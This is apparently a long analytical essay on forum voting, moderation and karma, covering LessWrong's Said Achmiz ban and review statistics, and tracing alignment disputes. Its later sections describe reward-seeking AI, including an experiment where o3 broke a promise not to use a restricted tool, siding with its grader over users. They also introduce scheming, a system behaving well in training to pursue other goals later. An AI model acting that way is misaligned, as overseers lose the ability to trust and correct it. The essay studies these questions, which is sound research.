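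People also hold back, like the survey participants who would keep most of their minority views to themselves, and some stop visiting, but moderation logs don't record either group.

### What one upvote does to the person who gets it

The best evidence on how feedback affects later contributions is an experiment that Wachs and colleagues published in April 2026. From June to October 2022, they used a program to pick new Stack Overflow questions at random. Each day they aimed to give 80 of these questions one or two anonymous upvotes and to follow another 200 as controls. The final sample had 22,856 users with one question each. The researchers registered their plan and main outcome in advance, which left them less room to pick a favorable result afterward.

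An upvote on a question adds 10 points to the asker's reputation. The median user in the sample had 15 points, so one upvote would raise that user's reputation by two thirds.

| | Asked another question | Answered someone else's question |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, within 4 weeks | 27.1% | 16.3% |
| Users who got an upvote, within 4 weeks | 28.8% | 18.4% |
| Relative increase at 4 weeks | 6.3% | 12.9% |
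| Relative increase at 12 weeks | 1.1% (could be chance) | 6.4% |
| Largest share of the effect that extra answers could explain | 20% | 65% |

An added upvote led about 17 more users in a thousand to ask another question and about 21 more to answer someone else's. A second upvote had no detectable effect, but the experiment had at most a 30% chance of detecting a small one.

The upvote encouraged the asker, but it also moved the question up the site's lists, where more people saw and answered it. The share of questions answered rose by about 9 percentage points from 55.8%. Askers who come back after getting an answer may therefore be responding to the answer rather than to the upvote.

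Wachs and colleagues estimated how much of the increase in later activity answers could explain, using questions that had no answer at the start. An upvote raised the chance that such a question got an answer by 7.9 points. In the control group, users who got an answer were 18.7 points more likely to answer other people's questions later. If getting an answer caused that whole difference, the extra answers would account for 0.079 × 18.7, or about 1.5 points, of the 2.3-point increase in answering. The same calculation for asking gives 0.5 of 2.7 points. These are upper limits, because keen users probably write clearer questions and would have stayed active anyway. The limit for answering is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 98% of the increase.

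Missing questions are a problem for the experiment. Users or moderators deleted about a fifth of the questions before the four-week check. Among the rest, 20.7% of the controls had an answer when the experiment began, compared with about 14% of the upvoted questions. Wachs and colleagues attribute the gap to deletions, since people delete unanswered questions more often and the control group lost more questions overall. But the control group lost 33% of its questions and the upvoted group lost 30%, a difference too small to produce the gap if both groups began with equal shares of answered questions. Something else probably differed between the groups, such as when the program recorded them. The effects are at least as large among questions with no answer at the start, so the imbalance doesn't obviously explain them, but it is a reason not to rely on their exact size.

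The experiment measured whether people contributed again, not the quality of what they wrote. Other research that Wachs and colleagues cite suggests that feedback also affects what people write. Reddit users who received a "Gold" award, which another user pays for, posted more, but their new posts were more similar to the one that earned it. If upvotes on a technical forum work the same way, people whose praise is upvoted will write more praise.

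### Downvotes, posted rules and explanations

Nobody in the Stack Overflow experiment received a random downvote. In the best-known study of what users do after being downvoted, published in 2014, Justin Cheng, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jure Leskovec compared people on four news sites who had written comments of similar quality but received different votes. The downvoted users then wrote more comments, wrote worse ones, and gave other people more downvotes. Upvoted users didn't write more, and users who got no votes were the most likely to leave.

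The result for upvotes conflicts with the Stack Overflow experiment, which is stronger evidence because it assigned votes at random. Cheng and his colleagues had to assume that their measure of quality captured whatever voters had reacted to. News commenters may also differ from programmers. But if Cheng's findings apply to technical forums, downvoting a hostile critic will produce more hostile criticism, and ignoring a careful objection is more likely to make its writer leave than downvoting it.

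Moderators can also influence what people write before anything needs removing. In an experiment with Reddit moderators, J. Nathan Matias posted the rules of r/science at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers to those discussions were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers taking part rose by 70% on average. Moderation that looks stricter therefore doesn't necessarily reduce participation, at least where fear of harassment had kept people away.

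A later experiment on r/worldnews tried to get more evidence into discussions of tabloid stories. From November 2016 to January 2017, software assigned 840 posts at random to have no notice, a notice encouraging people to link to evidence, or one that also encouraged them to downvote unreliable articles. Without a notice, 3.5% of comments contained a link. The notices raised this by 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. They also led people to comment more, so the number of comments with links roughly doubled. (The results describe this as an increase of 201%, but the model behind it predicts two such comments where there would have been one, which is an increase of 101%.)

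The result suggests that moderators of technical forums can get more objections by asking for them. But a link is only a rough sign of evidence, and nobody checked whether the links supported the commenters' claims.

Explaining removals may help too, but the evidence is weaker. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analyzed 32 million Reddit posts in 2019 and found that users who received an explanation had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from bots seemed to work about as well as those from people. But moderators may be more willing to give explanations to users who seem likely to improve, which would produce the same pattern even if the explanations had no effect.

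### Authors who moderate their own threads

LessWrong lets authors with enough karma delete comments on their posts or ban particular users from commenting there. *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018) also raised the idea of private comments, visible only to the commenter and the post's author. A private objection might help an author who takes it seriously, but later readers wouldn't know that anyone had made it.

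The LessWrong team agreed in 2018 to add a public moderation log, so that readers could notice if an author was deleting many comments without a trace. Said Achmiz, a frequent commenter whom the site later banned, suggested the log. Posts on the site now link to it. It can show a pattern of deletions, but not the comments people never wrote because they expected an author to delete them.

In 2018, one user illustrated this with another person's comment, which summarized a scientific paper that cast doubt on some effects of meditation. The user called the comment the most valuable thing they had ever read on the subject. It appeared under a post by someone who favored meditation. The commenter had never published a post of his own, so he probably wouldn't have written the summary anywhere if the poster had asked for no criticism.

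The moderators answer that authors don't owe their critics a platform, and that critics can write their own posts. One example in their favor is "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply to Yudkowsky that became the second most upvoted post in the site's history. But its author, Paul Christiano, was already well known in the field. Another commenter pointed out that debate in separate posts is slower and harder to follow than debate in comments, and that readers of the original may never find the reply. This matters most for short objections, because few people would write a whole post to say that a test set overlaps with the training data.

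### The ban of Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz spent years asking LessWrong's authors for definitions, examples and evidence, and helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for the site. In 2025, Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, banned him for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) lists earlier attempts to settle the matter, including warnings and a three-month limit of three comments per post per week. Four of the resulting discussions totaled about 192,000 words.

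The moderators argue that Achmiz's way of criticizing people drove writers away. Habryka guesses that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment, so a commenter who spends an hour a day on such comments could create five hours of work for authors. According to Habryka, Achmiz would ask what looked like an innocent question, dismiss the answer as inadequate and then deny that he had implied any criticism. Authors felt they had to reply, because silence would look like an admission of ignorance. Many left the exchange believing that much of LessWrong disliked them, and some probably didn't post again.

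Habryka also thinks votes misled these authors. He suspects that about three replies into a thread, almost all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. An author whose replies keep losing points may conclude that the whole site disagrees. But moderators don't normally look at who voted, and Habryka says he isn't confident that this is what happened.

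Part of the argument for a long ban is deterrence. If someone gains g from bad behavior and moderators catch it with probability p, the penalty must exceed g/p to deter them. Habryka argues that hidden hostility is hard to prove, so p is low and the penalty should be high. But people can also easily see hidden hostility where there is none. If moderators can't reliably distinguish it from bluntness, a harsher penalty also does more harm to people who were only asking a question, and it gives everyone else a reason to ask fewer questions.

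Critics of the ban think demanding questions are a large part of what makes the forum worth reading. In replies that Habryka quotes, Achmiz says a request for clarification is neither an attack nor a criticism. He argues that the author of a sound post can answer and end the exchange, and that readers ought to know if an author can't define a central term or give an example. He says he asks such questions because nobody else does. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) describes him as the best person to have around when its author fears fooling themselves, and adds, "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." On this view, the forum does better to lose a few authors who won't explain their ideas than to keep ideas nobody has tested.

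The two sides agree on some points. Habryka accepts that LessWrong's forceful criticism of bad ideas is rare and valuable, and that Achmiz helped keep members from only praising one another. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, wrote in 2023 that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and that the first few in a thread were usually worthwhile. The problem was the long disputes that followed. This supports limiting the length of such disputes, which was the aim of the three-month limit. Habryka says Achmiz behaved better for a few months afterward, then returned to calling for public disapproval of authors who used their moderation tools.

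Most of the evidence on each side comes from people who had a reason to speak up. Authors who felt hurt complained to the moderators, while a reader who learned something from Achmiz's questions had no reason to contact them. Isha Yiras Hashem, one such reader, used to read whatever he wrote on the site and thinks it improved how she structures her paragraphs. The moderators also say that many "top authors" named Achmiz as a reason not to post, but another user objected that one person described this way had written only five posts in 13 years.

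Banning one user can drive away others. One user replied to the ban announcement by calling the ban "a critical step backwards for this site" and saying this would be their last disagreement with the moderators. Habryka had asked people who leave over such decisions to say so publicly, which helps a little, but most people who stop reading a forum don't announce it.

### Fewer comments between leading authors

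In *No comment*, DirectedEvolution (2026) argues that LessWrong's top authors comment less on one another's posts than they used to. DirectedEvolution looked back at early LessWrong and two related blogs, Overcoming Bias and Slate Star Codex, where leading writers seemed to comment on each other's work much more often. DirectedEvolution thinks that amateur writers keep going because they feel part of a running conversation with people they want to influence. Paying for posts doesn't replace that feeling. People who had liked DirectedEvolution's free posts commissioned new ones and were often disappointed.

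The theory fits the finding that Stack Overflow users contributed more after someone answered them. If leading authors used to be the best at finding mistakes in one another's work, the theory would also mean that today's posts receive less expert criticism, however many comments they get.

Leading authors could comment less on one another for reasons unrelated to feedback. Suppose an author reads 20 of the 50 posts published in a month, and ten of the 50 are by other leading authors. If she chooses at random, she will read four of those ten on average. If the site grows to 500 posts a month, still with ten by other leading authors, and she still reads 20, she will read fewer than one of the ten on average. Her comments on them will fall by 90% even though she is just as willing to comment. Real readers look for authors they know, so the actual effect would be smaller. Following the same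 authors over time will also show a decline in almost any case, because people who became famous through early LessWrong have had many years to find other work. A fairer comparison would choose the leading authors separately for each year and measure how often they commented on the posts they had opened.

DirectedEvolution suggests other possible causes of the site's wider decline, including competition from Substack and AI chatbots, and newcomers who come for AI rather than rationality. In *sunwillrise's shortform*, sunwillrise lists well-known writers who had become less active, including Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, who were down to about one comment every three months. The same user warns that without steady, pointed criticism, comment sections turn into mutual praise. A list of departures can't show whether people left because of harsh comments, a lack of good ones, or a new job. Some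 of the earliest departures were for work, as Yudkowsky left to do research full-time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other leading writers took jobs there or elsewhere.

### What would tell the two cases apart

If the moderators are right, authors whom Achmiz had often questioned should have posted more after the ban than similar authors he had left alone. If the critics are right, some of the questions he used to ask should have disappeared from the forum. Both could be true, in which case there would have been more posts but less scrutiny of them.

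LessWrong's total activity doesn't show whether Achmiz was a main cause of its decline. DirectedEvolution was still describing a decline more than a year after he was banned, which is weak evidence that he wasn't. But the number of posts might have fallen faster if he had stayed, and growing interest in AI was changing the site at the same time.

Comparing authors would be better, but if 40% of first-time authors normally write a second post, a study would need about 1,500 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. One commenter may never have questioned that many newcomers. Achmiz also chose which posts to question, and people who write vague posts may be less likely to return regardless of who comments.

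The critics' prediction is easier to test. Researchers could take a few hundred posts from before and after the ban, remove the comments, and ask specialists to note any central claim that lacked a definition, an example or evidence. They could then check how often a commenter had asked about each gap and whether the author had given a useful answer. If the share of gaps that someone asked about stayed the same, other users had taken over asking these questions. If it fell, the ban would be one plausible cause, and a more likely one if the fall was concentrated in the subjects Achmiz used to comment on.

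## How forum scores help decide what alignment researchers read and cite

A high score can bring a post new readers long after people stop voting on it, because others use scores to choose what to feature, review and recommend. An alignment researcher may first see a post in a weekly email, on a "best of" page or in a colleague's reading list, without knowing how votes helped it get there.

### From the front page to a citation

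| Step | Who decides | Does the post's karma count? |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's latest posts | Voters, through a formula | Yes |
| LessWrong's recommendations | Software, within the team's limits | Votes are one input |
| EA Forum's featured page | A moderator | Yes, above 100 points |
| LessWrong's curated posts | Moderators | Informally |
| LessWrong's annual review | Users who nominate, review and vote | Not directly |
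| Best of LessWrong | Review voters, then moderators | Only through the review |
| Reading lists | Whoever maintains the list | No fixed rule |
| Citations in papers | The papers' authors | No fixed rule |

LessWrong ranks its latest posts by weighing karma against age, with a default boost for posts about rationality and about how the world works. The team added the boost when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else, so an AI post is slightly less visible by default than a rationality post with the same karma and age.

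Logged-in users get half of their front page from this list and half from a recommendation engine, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. The engine learns from what people click, whether they scroll to the comments, and how they vote. In early tests, people clicked on its picks 20–30% more often than a control group did on theirs, but the developers found that it did so by showing the most clickbait-like posts. Votes didn't help much, because they were rare and people voted on clickbait too. The developers then required half of the engine's picks to be more than a year old. People vote much less on old posts, so a revived post mostly keeps the score its first readers gave it.

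The EA Forum is experimenting with a homepage where a moderator features posts that could change how someone uses their money or career to do good. Nearly all posts above 100 karma are also featured, except announcements and a few other categories, to compensate for the moderator's blind spots. *The Featured Page* predicts that moderators will choose about six posts a week and that karma will add about two. It also expresses the hope that the forum's discussions will influence where the movement's money and talent go, so being featured could matter to a research group looking for funding. But *Forum update* (2023) reported that most of the forum's traffic went directly to individual posts, so links from newsletters, reading lists and other posts may matter more than the homepage.

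Moderators also choose LessWrong's curated posts, which are emailed to a mailing list. More than half of the subscribers typically open the email. In *Brief comment on featured*, an early defense of this arrangement, a moderator argued that karma undervalues posts that summarize long discussions. Authors can also ask moderators why they chose a post, but can only guess why voters liked it. The moderator still took a lot of guidance from karma, and admitted that the choices so far had mostly reflected three people's views.

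Members of the Alignment Forum can promote posts and comments to it from LessWrong, as *Welcome and FAQ* explains. The Alignment Forum's separate karma score is the closest thing on either forum to a vote by specialists, but its value depends on who becomes a member. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, the person taking over admissions planned to read candidates' comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?"

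Reading lists depend even more on individual choices. LessWrong's moderators pick the series of posts they think belong in the site's "intellectual canon". A text can apparently also stay on a list because nobody gets around to replacing it. The Alignment Forum's advice for beginners, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, linked to four texts. Readers complained that it included nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Someone with editing rights agreed that it needed an update and offered to use almost any paragraph a reader sent in.

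The link from karma to citations is the hardest to establish. Researchers can't cite a post they don't know about, so visibility must help. But many well-known posts on these forums announce papers that specialists would have found anyway. And "Toy Models of Superposition", which interpretability researchers cite heavily, came only 73rd in LessWrong's review of 2022 posts. Testing whether forum votes cause citations would require comparing papers of similar quality whose posts got different early votes for reasons unrelated to their content.

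### Who votes in the annual review

LessWrong calls its annual review "kind of like our site's peer review process". Users spend two weeks nominating posts with preliminary votes. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of written reviews, and those with at least one review go on to a final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10 and a vote of strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can cast eleven of the strongest votes or 50 votes of strength 4.

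LessWrong's review of 2024 posts ended in February 2026. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 got at least one review and a positive vote total. The top 50, about 1% of the year's posts, went into the Best of LessWrong collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, but only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes.

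The vote count in LessWrong's annual review doesn't include a post's karma, but it multiplies each vote by the weight of the voter's strong vote, so a vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts three times as much as one from someone with 100. Experienced users also vote on more posts. In the review of 2022 posts, people with at least 1,000 karma made up 36% of the voters and cast 56% of the votes, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*.

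Voters with at least 1,000 karma don't always agree with voters as a whole. In the review of 2020 posts, they preferred a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive, while voters as a whole put a project for estimating the risk of catching COVID first. The rest of the top ten was almost the same for both groups.

Moderators treat the result of the vote as a strong guide but can depart from it. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a page that sorts each year's top 50 posts into six "books", including "AI Strategy" and "Technical AI Safety". Many of the voters are probably not experts, though someone new to alignment might reasonably assume that experts selected the technical book. One voter complained that much of the AI material was too technical for them to make an informed choice. AI posts still do well. They made up eight of the top ten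 from 2022, including a short story.

The review also gives objections a second chance, because the site shows any critical review with at least 10 karma wherever it highlights the reviewed post. A comment on *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), which announced the latest review, gave the example of AI control, research on getting useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. A post on the subject was a leading candidate in the previous review, and people who skim the "best of" page now see a critique by John Wentworth along with it. A rule like this could have helped the stranger's objection in the probe thread, since a critical review doesn't have to compete with praise from two years earlier.

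But critics also have a reason to stay silent. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so the first person to criticize it may help it win. Another commenter suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count toward this requirement.

A third wanted a separate vote to find the worst of the popular posts. Someone replied that people could already find them by comparing karma with the review results. That works for posts that reached the final vote, but users didn't nominate 4,155 of the posts from 2024. A popular post might be among them because people realized it was wrong or because they forgot about it.

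### How well karma predicts later judgment

Pace's *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible users voted in LessWrong's first review, which covered 75 posts. The correlation between a post's karma and its review votes was 0.355, so they shared about 13% of their variance. Excluding one post that voters seem to have punished because of its author raises the correlation to 0.425 and the shared variance to 18%.

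If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.355 would mean that the post with more karma also did better in the review in about 62% of pairs of posts. The estimate is imprecise because the sample has only 75 posts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.54. A LessWrong user noticed that review votes rose fairly steadily with karma up to about 150 points, but the pattern was much less clear above that. Herding could explain this, but so could the small number of posts with scores that high.

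*Karma Police* made a similar comparison using the EA Forum's review of its first decade of posts. It looked for the review's top 150 posts among the top 371 posts by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, which means that one accounts for about 22% of the variance in the other.

More than half of the 150 posts weren't on the karma list, and the analysis gave each of those a rank of 1,000, so the correlation depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The comparison also can't show how often high-karma posts did badly in the review, because it leaves those posts out. The number of missing posts is more informative than the correlation, because someone who had read only the 371 posts with the highest adjusted karma would have missed most of the 150 that users later rated highest.

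Neither correlation shows how well karma reflects whether a post is true. Reviewers could see each post's karma. They were also more likely to have read popular posts, and people mostly vote for what they have read. Both effects would raise the correlations even if the first voters had judged badly. The EA Forum's team had a related problem when it asked users to mark the most valuable posts of 2022. *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* acknowledges that the team had listed the posts by karma, which put popular posts at the top again.

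Selection can have the opposite effect and lower the correlation. Users had already narrowed 1,703 posts from 2018 down to 75, and karma is less useful for choosing among good posts than for telling good posts from bad ones. If the correlation across all posts was 0.6, and karma varied half as much among the selected posts as among all posts, the correlation among the selected posts would be about 0.35, close to the figure LessWrong found. Nobody knows whether selection narrowed the range of karma this much, so the true relationship could be weaker or stronger than the published figure.

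Voters in the review also rate how important a post was, which is different from whether it was right. Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone came first among the posts from 2022, and Christiano's partial rebuttal came third. Where the two posts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but voters could sensibly rate both as important.

Discussion changes some results. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed the leading posts after the nomination stage. Six of the first seven finished in the top nine, but "Simulators", a post about how to think of language models, fell from third to fifteenth. The other six may have stayed near the top because voters held firm opinions, or because voters followed the preliminary totals, which they could see before the final vote.

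### The same posts on two forums

Many authors publish the same post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so it gets two scores. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* (Kniejski, 2025) compares the scores of 189 such posts from March to September 2025.

| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma per point of EA Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| AI safety: risks, predictions and scenarios | 71 | 1.50 |
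| AI safety: practical advice and hiring | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety: facts and news | 32 | 0.80 |
| Choosing causes and maximizing impact | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other causes, such as animal welfare | 11 | 0.34 |

Among AI safety posts, those about risks and possible futures did best on LessWrong. Relative to their EA Forum scores, they got nearly twice as much LessWrong karma as posts about facts and news. If the same is true of posts that appear only on LessWrong, its front page will favor speculation about AI over reports of what has happened.

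Kniejski used EA Forum karma as a stand-in for quality, but karma also reflects the tastes of EA Forum voters. The ratios could mean that LessWrong voters overrate scenarios, that EA Forum voters underrate them, or that the two audiences want different things. The category is also a mixture, because it includes every AI safety post that didn't fit into the other two.

A few popular posts also strongly influence the ratios. Kniejski's model assumes that a post with no karma on one forum has none on the other, so it fits a straight line through zero. This makes a post with 243 points on the EA Forum count about 24 times as much as one with 50. One post in the sample, the announcement of a video about an AI scenario, got 243 points on the EA Forum and only 54 on LessWrong. It pulled down the figure for facts and news, so the real gap between that category and the others is probably smaller.

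### Whether visible replies change minds

A post that reaches a "best of" page brings its comments along, or at least a link to them. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested whether comments affect how later readers respond to a post. They ran advertisements about racial justice for the campaign group Color of Change, and the advertisements reached about a million Facebook users in the United States. Some users saw a post with no comments. Others saw the same post with two supportive comments, two opposing ones or one of each. The comments came from real users, and the researchers hid new ones so that participants wouldn't influence one another.

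Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. But people may react to a post because it annoys them, so Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment with similar material. There, opposing comments made participants less favorable to the group's cause and reduced donations to it by 7.2%.

If readers of technical threads behave the same way, the stranger's objection would influence them more than the compliment would, provided they saw it, so its low place on the page would matter a good deal. But an advertisement about racial justice is very different from a thread about a probe. Most people already have opinions on race, and a short Facebook comment rarely contains anything they can check. In a technical thread, a sound objection ought to change readers' minds. The experiment didn't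 vary the comments' scores, and it can't show whether a bad objection would also sway readers.

### Other reasons researchers agree

Suppose most alignment researchers accept a claim a year after a popular post argued for it. The votes may have helped persuade them, but the researchers may also have read the same experiments, or the argument may simply be good. In either of the last two cases, the votes would have spread a correct idea faster.

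Shared evidence explains agreement on narrow questions better than agreement on broad ones. Researchers can settle what happened in an experiment on a language model by repeating it. But much of the research is motivated by the question of whether and how AI will cause a catastrophe, and *Are we full of bullshit?* points out that it is unclear how much such experiments reveal about that.

Employers and funders could produce agreement too. People who doubt an organisation's approach are less likely to apply for a job there, and those who lose faith in it may leave. *Karma Police* says that some of the EA Forum's top posts were written as part of their authors' jobs, so an employer's priorities can affect which posts there are to vote on. Funders choose which questions researchers have time to study. *The Featured Page* says that many of the forum's authors want to influence "decision-makers",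 which gives them a reason to write about what decision-makers already care about.

Researchers also talk in offices and comment on one another's drafts. If a group has already settled a question in private, its members may upvote a post about it as soon as it appears. Their votes would then reflect an earlier agreement, although to an outsider the post would seem to have created it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If evidence is responsible, researchers who know the experiments but don't read the forums should reach the same conclusion. If employers are responsible, opinions should differ between organisations and shift when people change jobs. If private discussion came first, people close to the author should have held the view before the post appeared. More than one explanation can be true of the same claim.

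A survey could ask researchers what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Something close to the first question is easy to ask on a forum. In January 2021, a LessWrong user polled readers on 26 claims from posts in the 2019 review. Suppose 40% of researchers accept a claim, but researchers guess on average that 70% do. If popular posts mostly favor the claim, the forum may be giving researchers a false picture of the field. But the gap wouldn't show that votes had changed anyone's own belief. Accurate guesses wouldn't rule out an effect either, because votes could have influenced both beliefs and guesses.

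Neither the experiments on early votes nor Donati and Song's on comments isolated the effect of a score on what alignment researchers believe. A direct test would show a post's score to a random half of its readers, hide it from the rest, and ask everyone to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the main claim is to be true. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the test would need about 390 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. That is more than twice the number of people who voted in LessWrong's latest review. The test would need fewer people if each of them judged several posts, with the score randomly shown or hidden for each post.

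## Three alignment disputes traced through their threads

Readers can still follow three disputes about AI alignment from the original post to later evidence or revisions. They concern whether trained AI systems come to want reward, whether counting possible goals is a sound way to predict deception, and whether a forecast of rapid AI progress rested on a good model. These cases illustrate what votes, ranking and edits can do to arguments, but they can't establish how common distortion is, because all three disputes became famous, along with the objections raised in them. If a good objection goes unseen, the dispute is unlikely to become famous enough to study.

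### Whether trained systems want reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number called reward. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Many people concluded that a very capable system trained this way would seek reward itself, and might seize control of whatever produces it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, argued against this in July 2022. His *Reward is not the optimization target* made two separate claims.

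Turner predicts that neural networks trained with reward "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". He also thinks people should see reward as a tool that shapes a network, not as a statement of how good an outcome is. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't deny that trained agents earn a lot of reward, and he expects some to care about it a little.

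Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Because the robot wasn't thinking about the button, no thought about the button gets stronger. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, and it has a reason not to, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash. Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get high reward. He says evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal.

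The strongest objection was probably Paul Christiano's. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever will be rewarded should outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training should favor it. If a grader wrongly accepts one kind of bad answer, for example, an agent that aims at the grader's approval will give that answer and earn more reward than an agent that aims at the task. Steven Byrnes was more sympathetic to Turner but would have softened "won't" to "won't necessarily". Richard Ngo thought Turner had greatly overstated the point and that fewer researchers were making the mistake than Turner supposed.

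Christiano's comment appears first under the Alignment Forum copy of Turner's post, so ranking didn't hide this objection. A long, technical exchange follows it.

One listing of 2022's posts by karma puts the post eighteenth, with 375 points, but it came fifth in the later annual review, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. A post by Ajeya Cotra that Turner had considered searching for points of disagreement came tenth, so the "best of" collection includes more than one view of the subject.

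### What Turner changed, and where he said so

Turner originally wrote that agents which don't think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers". In November 2022, he replaced this with the weaker claim that such agents could develop a motivation to seek reward, but that this was only one direction their values might take.

He marked the change better than most authors do. In a dated note at the end of the main text, he admits that his original account of how reward works was "not true in general", and in a comment he gave the old and new wording side by side. But the note leaves out the change from "will not" to "might, but needn't", so readers have to find the comment to learn about it. One sentence of the post still uses the old terminology.

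A second note, from September 2023, appears near the top and limits the post to methods that directly adjust how likely an agent is to take each action, without giving it a model of its surroundings to plan with. The limit matters because, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports, the essayist Gwern had argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Voters in the review, which opened in December 2023, could see both notes, but people who upvoted the post in its first months were voting on a bolder version.

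In his own review, Turner called the post the most important one he wrote in 2022, but wished he had written it more plainly. Another reviewer, Olli Järviniemi, ranked it among the best posts of the year, then retracted the review. When Turner asked why, Järviniemi blamed insecurity about the details of the algorithms and "conforming to people who disagree with Turner on related topics". He then restored the review, clarifying that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and that the post is compatible with this.

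### What a 2026 experiment adds

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

The researchers trained the model further on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that presented claims about what the grader rewards as fact, because stating them in the prompt might make the model suspect a test. For each comparison they made two versions of the same model. One learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found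 that it couldn't finish a coding task without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the separate percentages. With either belief, the early model broke its promise much less often than it did before the extra training, probably because the documents contained so much about honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

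This counts against a strong reading of Turner's prediction. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, it kept its promise and left the task undone about nine times out of ten. That looks much like choosing reward over task completion.

But Turner's prediction was about valuing reward "intrinsically", which the experiment can't test. A model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, states that its definition doesn't distinguish the two. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested.

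This does not contradict Turner's claim about what reward is. Even if a model wants reward, it may want it because training strengthened that motive. Højmark and colleagues themselves cite Turner's post to support the point that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of it.

Turner had already withdrawn one of his reasons for doubting that reward-seeking would develop, in a follow-up from December 2025. He had assumed that agents would know nothing about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about it to strengthen. But language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, and he had admitted in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed this case. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To count as a counterexample, a system would have to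 choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 experiment didn't show any attempt to influence the signal.

A reader who opens only Turner's 2022 post will probably not learn that he has since dropped one of its arguments, because the dated notes stop in September 2023 and the change isn't in the main text. The follow-up, with 49 points, appears in a list of more than 200 posts and comments that link to the post, sorted by score. A direct rebuttal from September 2022, "Reward IS the Optimization Target", is last with −2. The score alone doesn't show whether voters thought the rebuttal was wrong, badly written or unnecessary. The o3 experiment has its own LessWrong thread, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, where one reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't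 yet learned to distrust the documents they are trained on.

Votes may have helped Turner's post find readers, but several of them also explained how its argument changed their minds. Järviniemi could repeat the terms of an earlier paper on the subject but didn't understand them until Turner's post made the idea "click". One of that paper's authors commented that the paper already contained the post's basic point. Some of the post's 375 points may therefore have been for explaining an idea well rather than for having it first.

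The clearest sign of social pressure in the thread is Järviniemi's retraction, which went against the popular post. The post's success on LessWrong didn't settle the matter elsewhere. Turner describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented the view the post attacks. Turner sent him the post, and Bengio disagreed with it. Another user suspected that they had misunderstood each other because Bengio was talking about what training searches for and Turner was talking about the trained system's goals.

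### Whether counting goals predicts deception

In this debate, a schemer is an AI system that behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other goals later. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a reason to expect schemers. A system with almost any long-term goal could see that behaving well in training would help it survive and gain power. Many goals could therefore produce a schemer, while relatively few would make a system behave well for the right reasons. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

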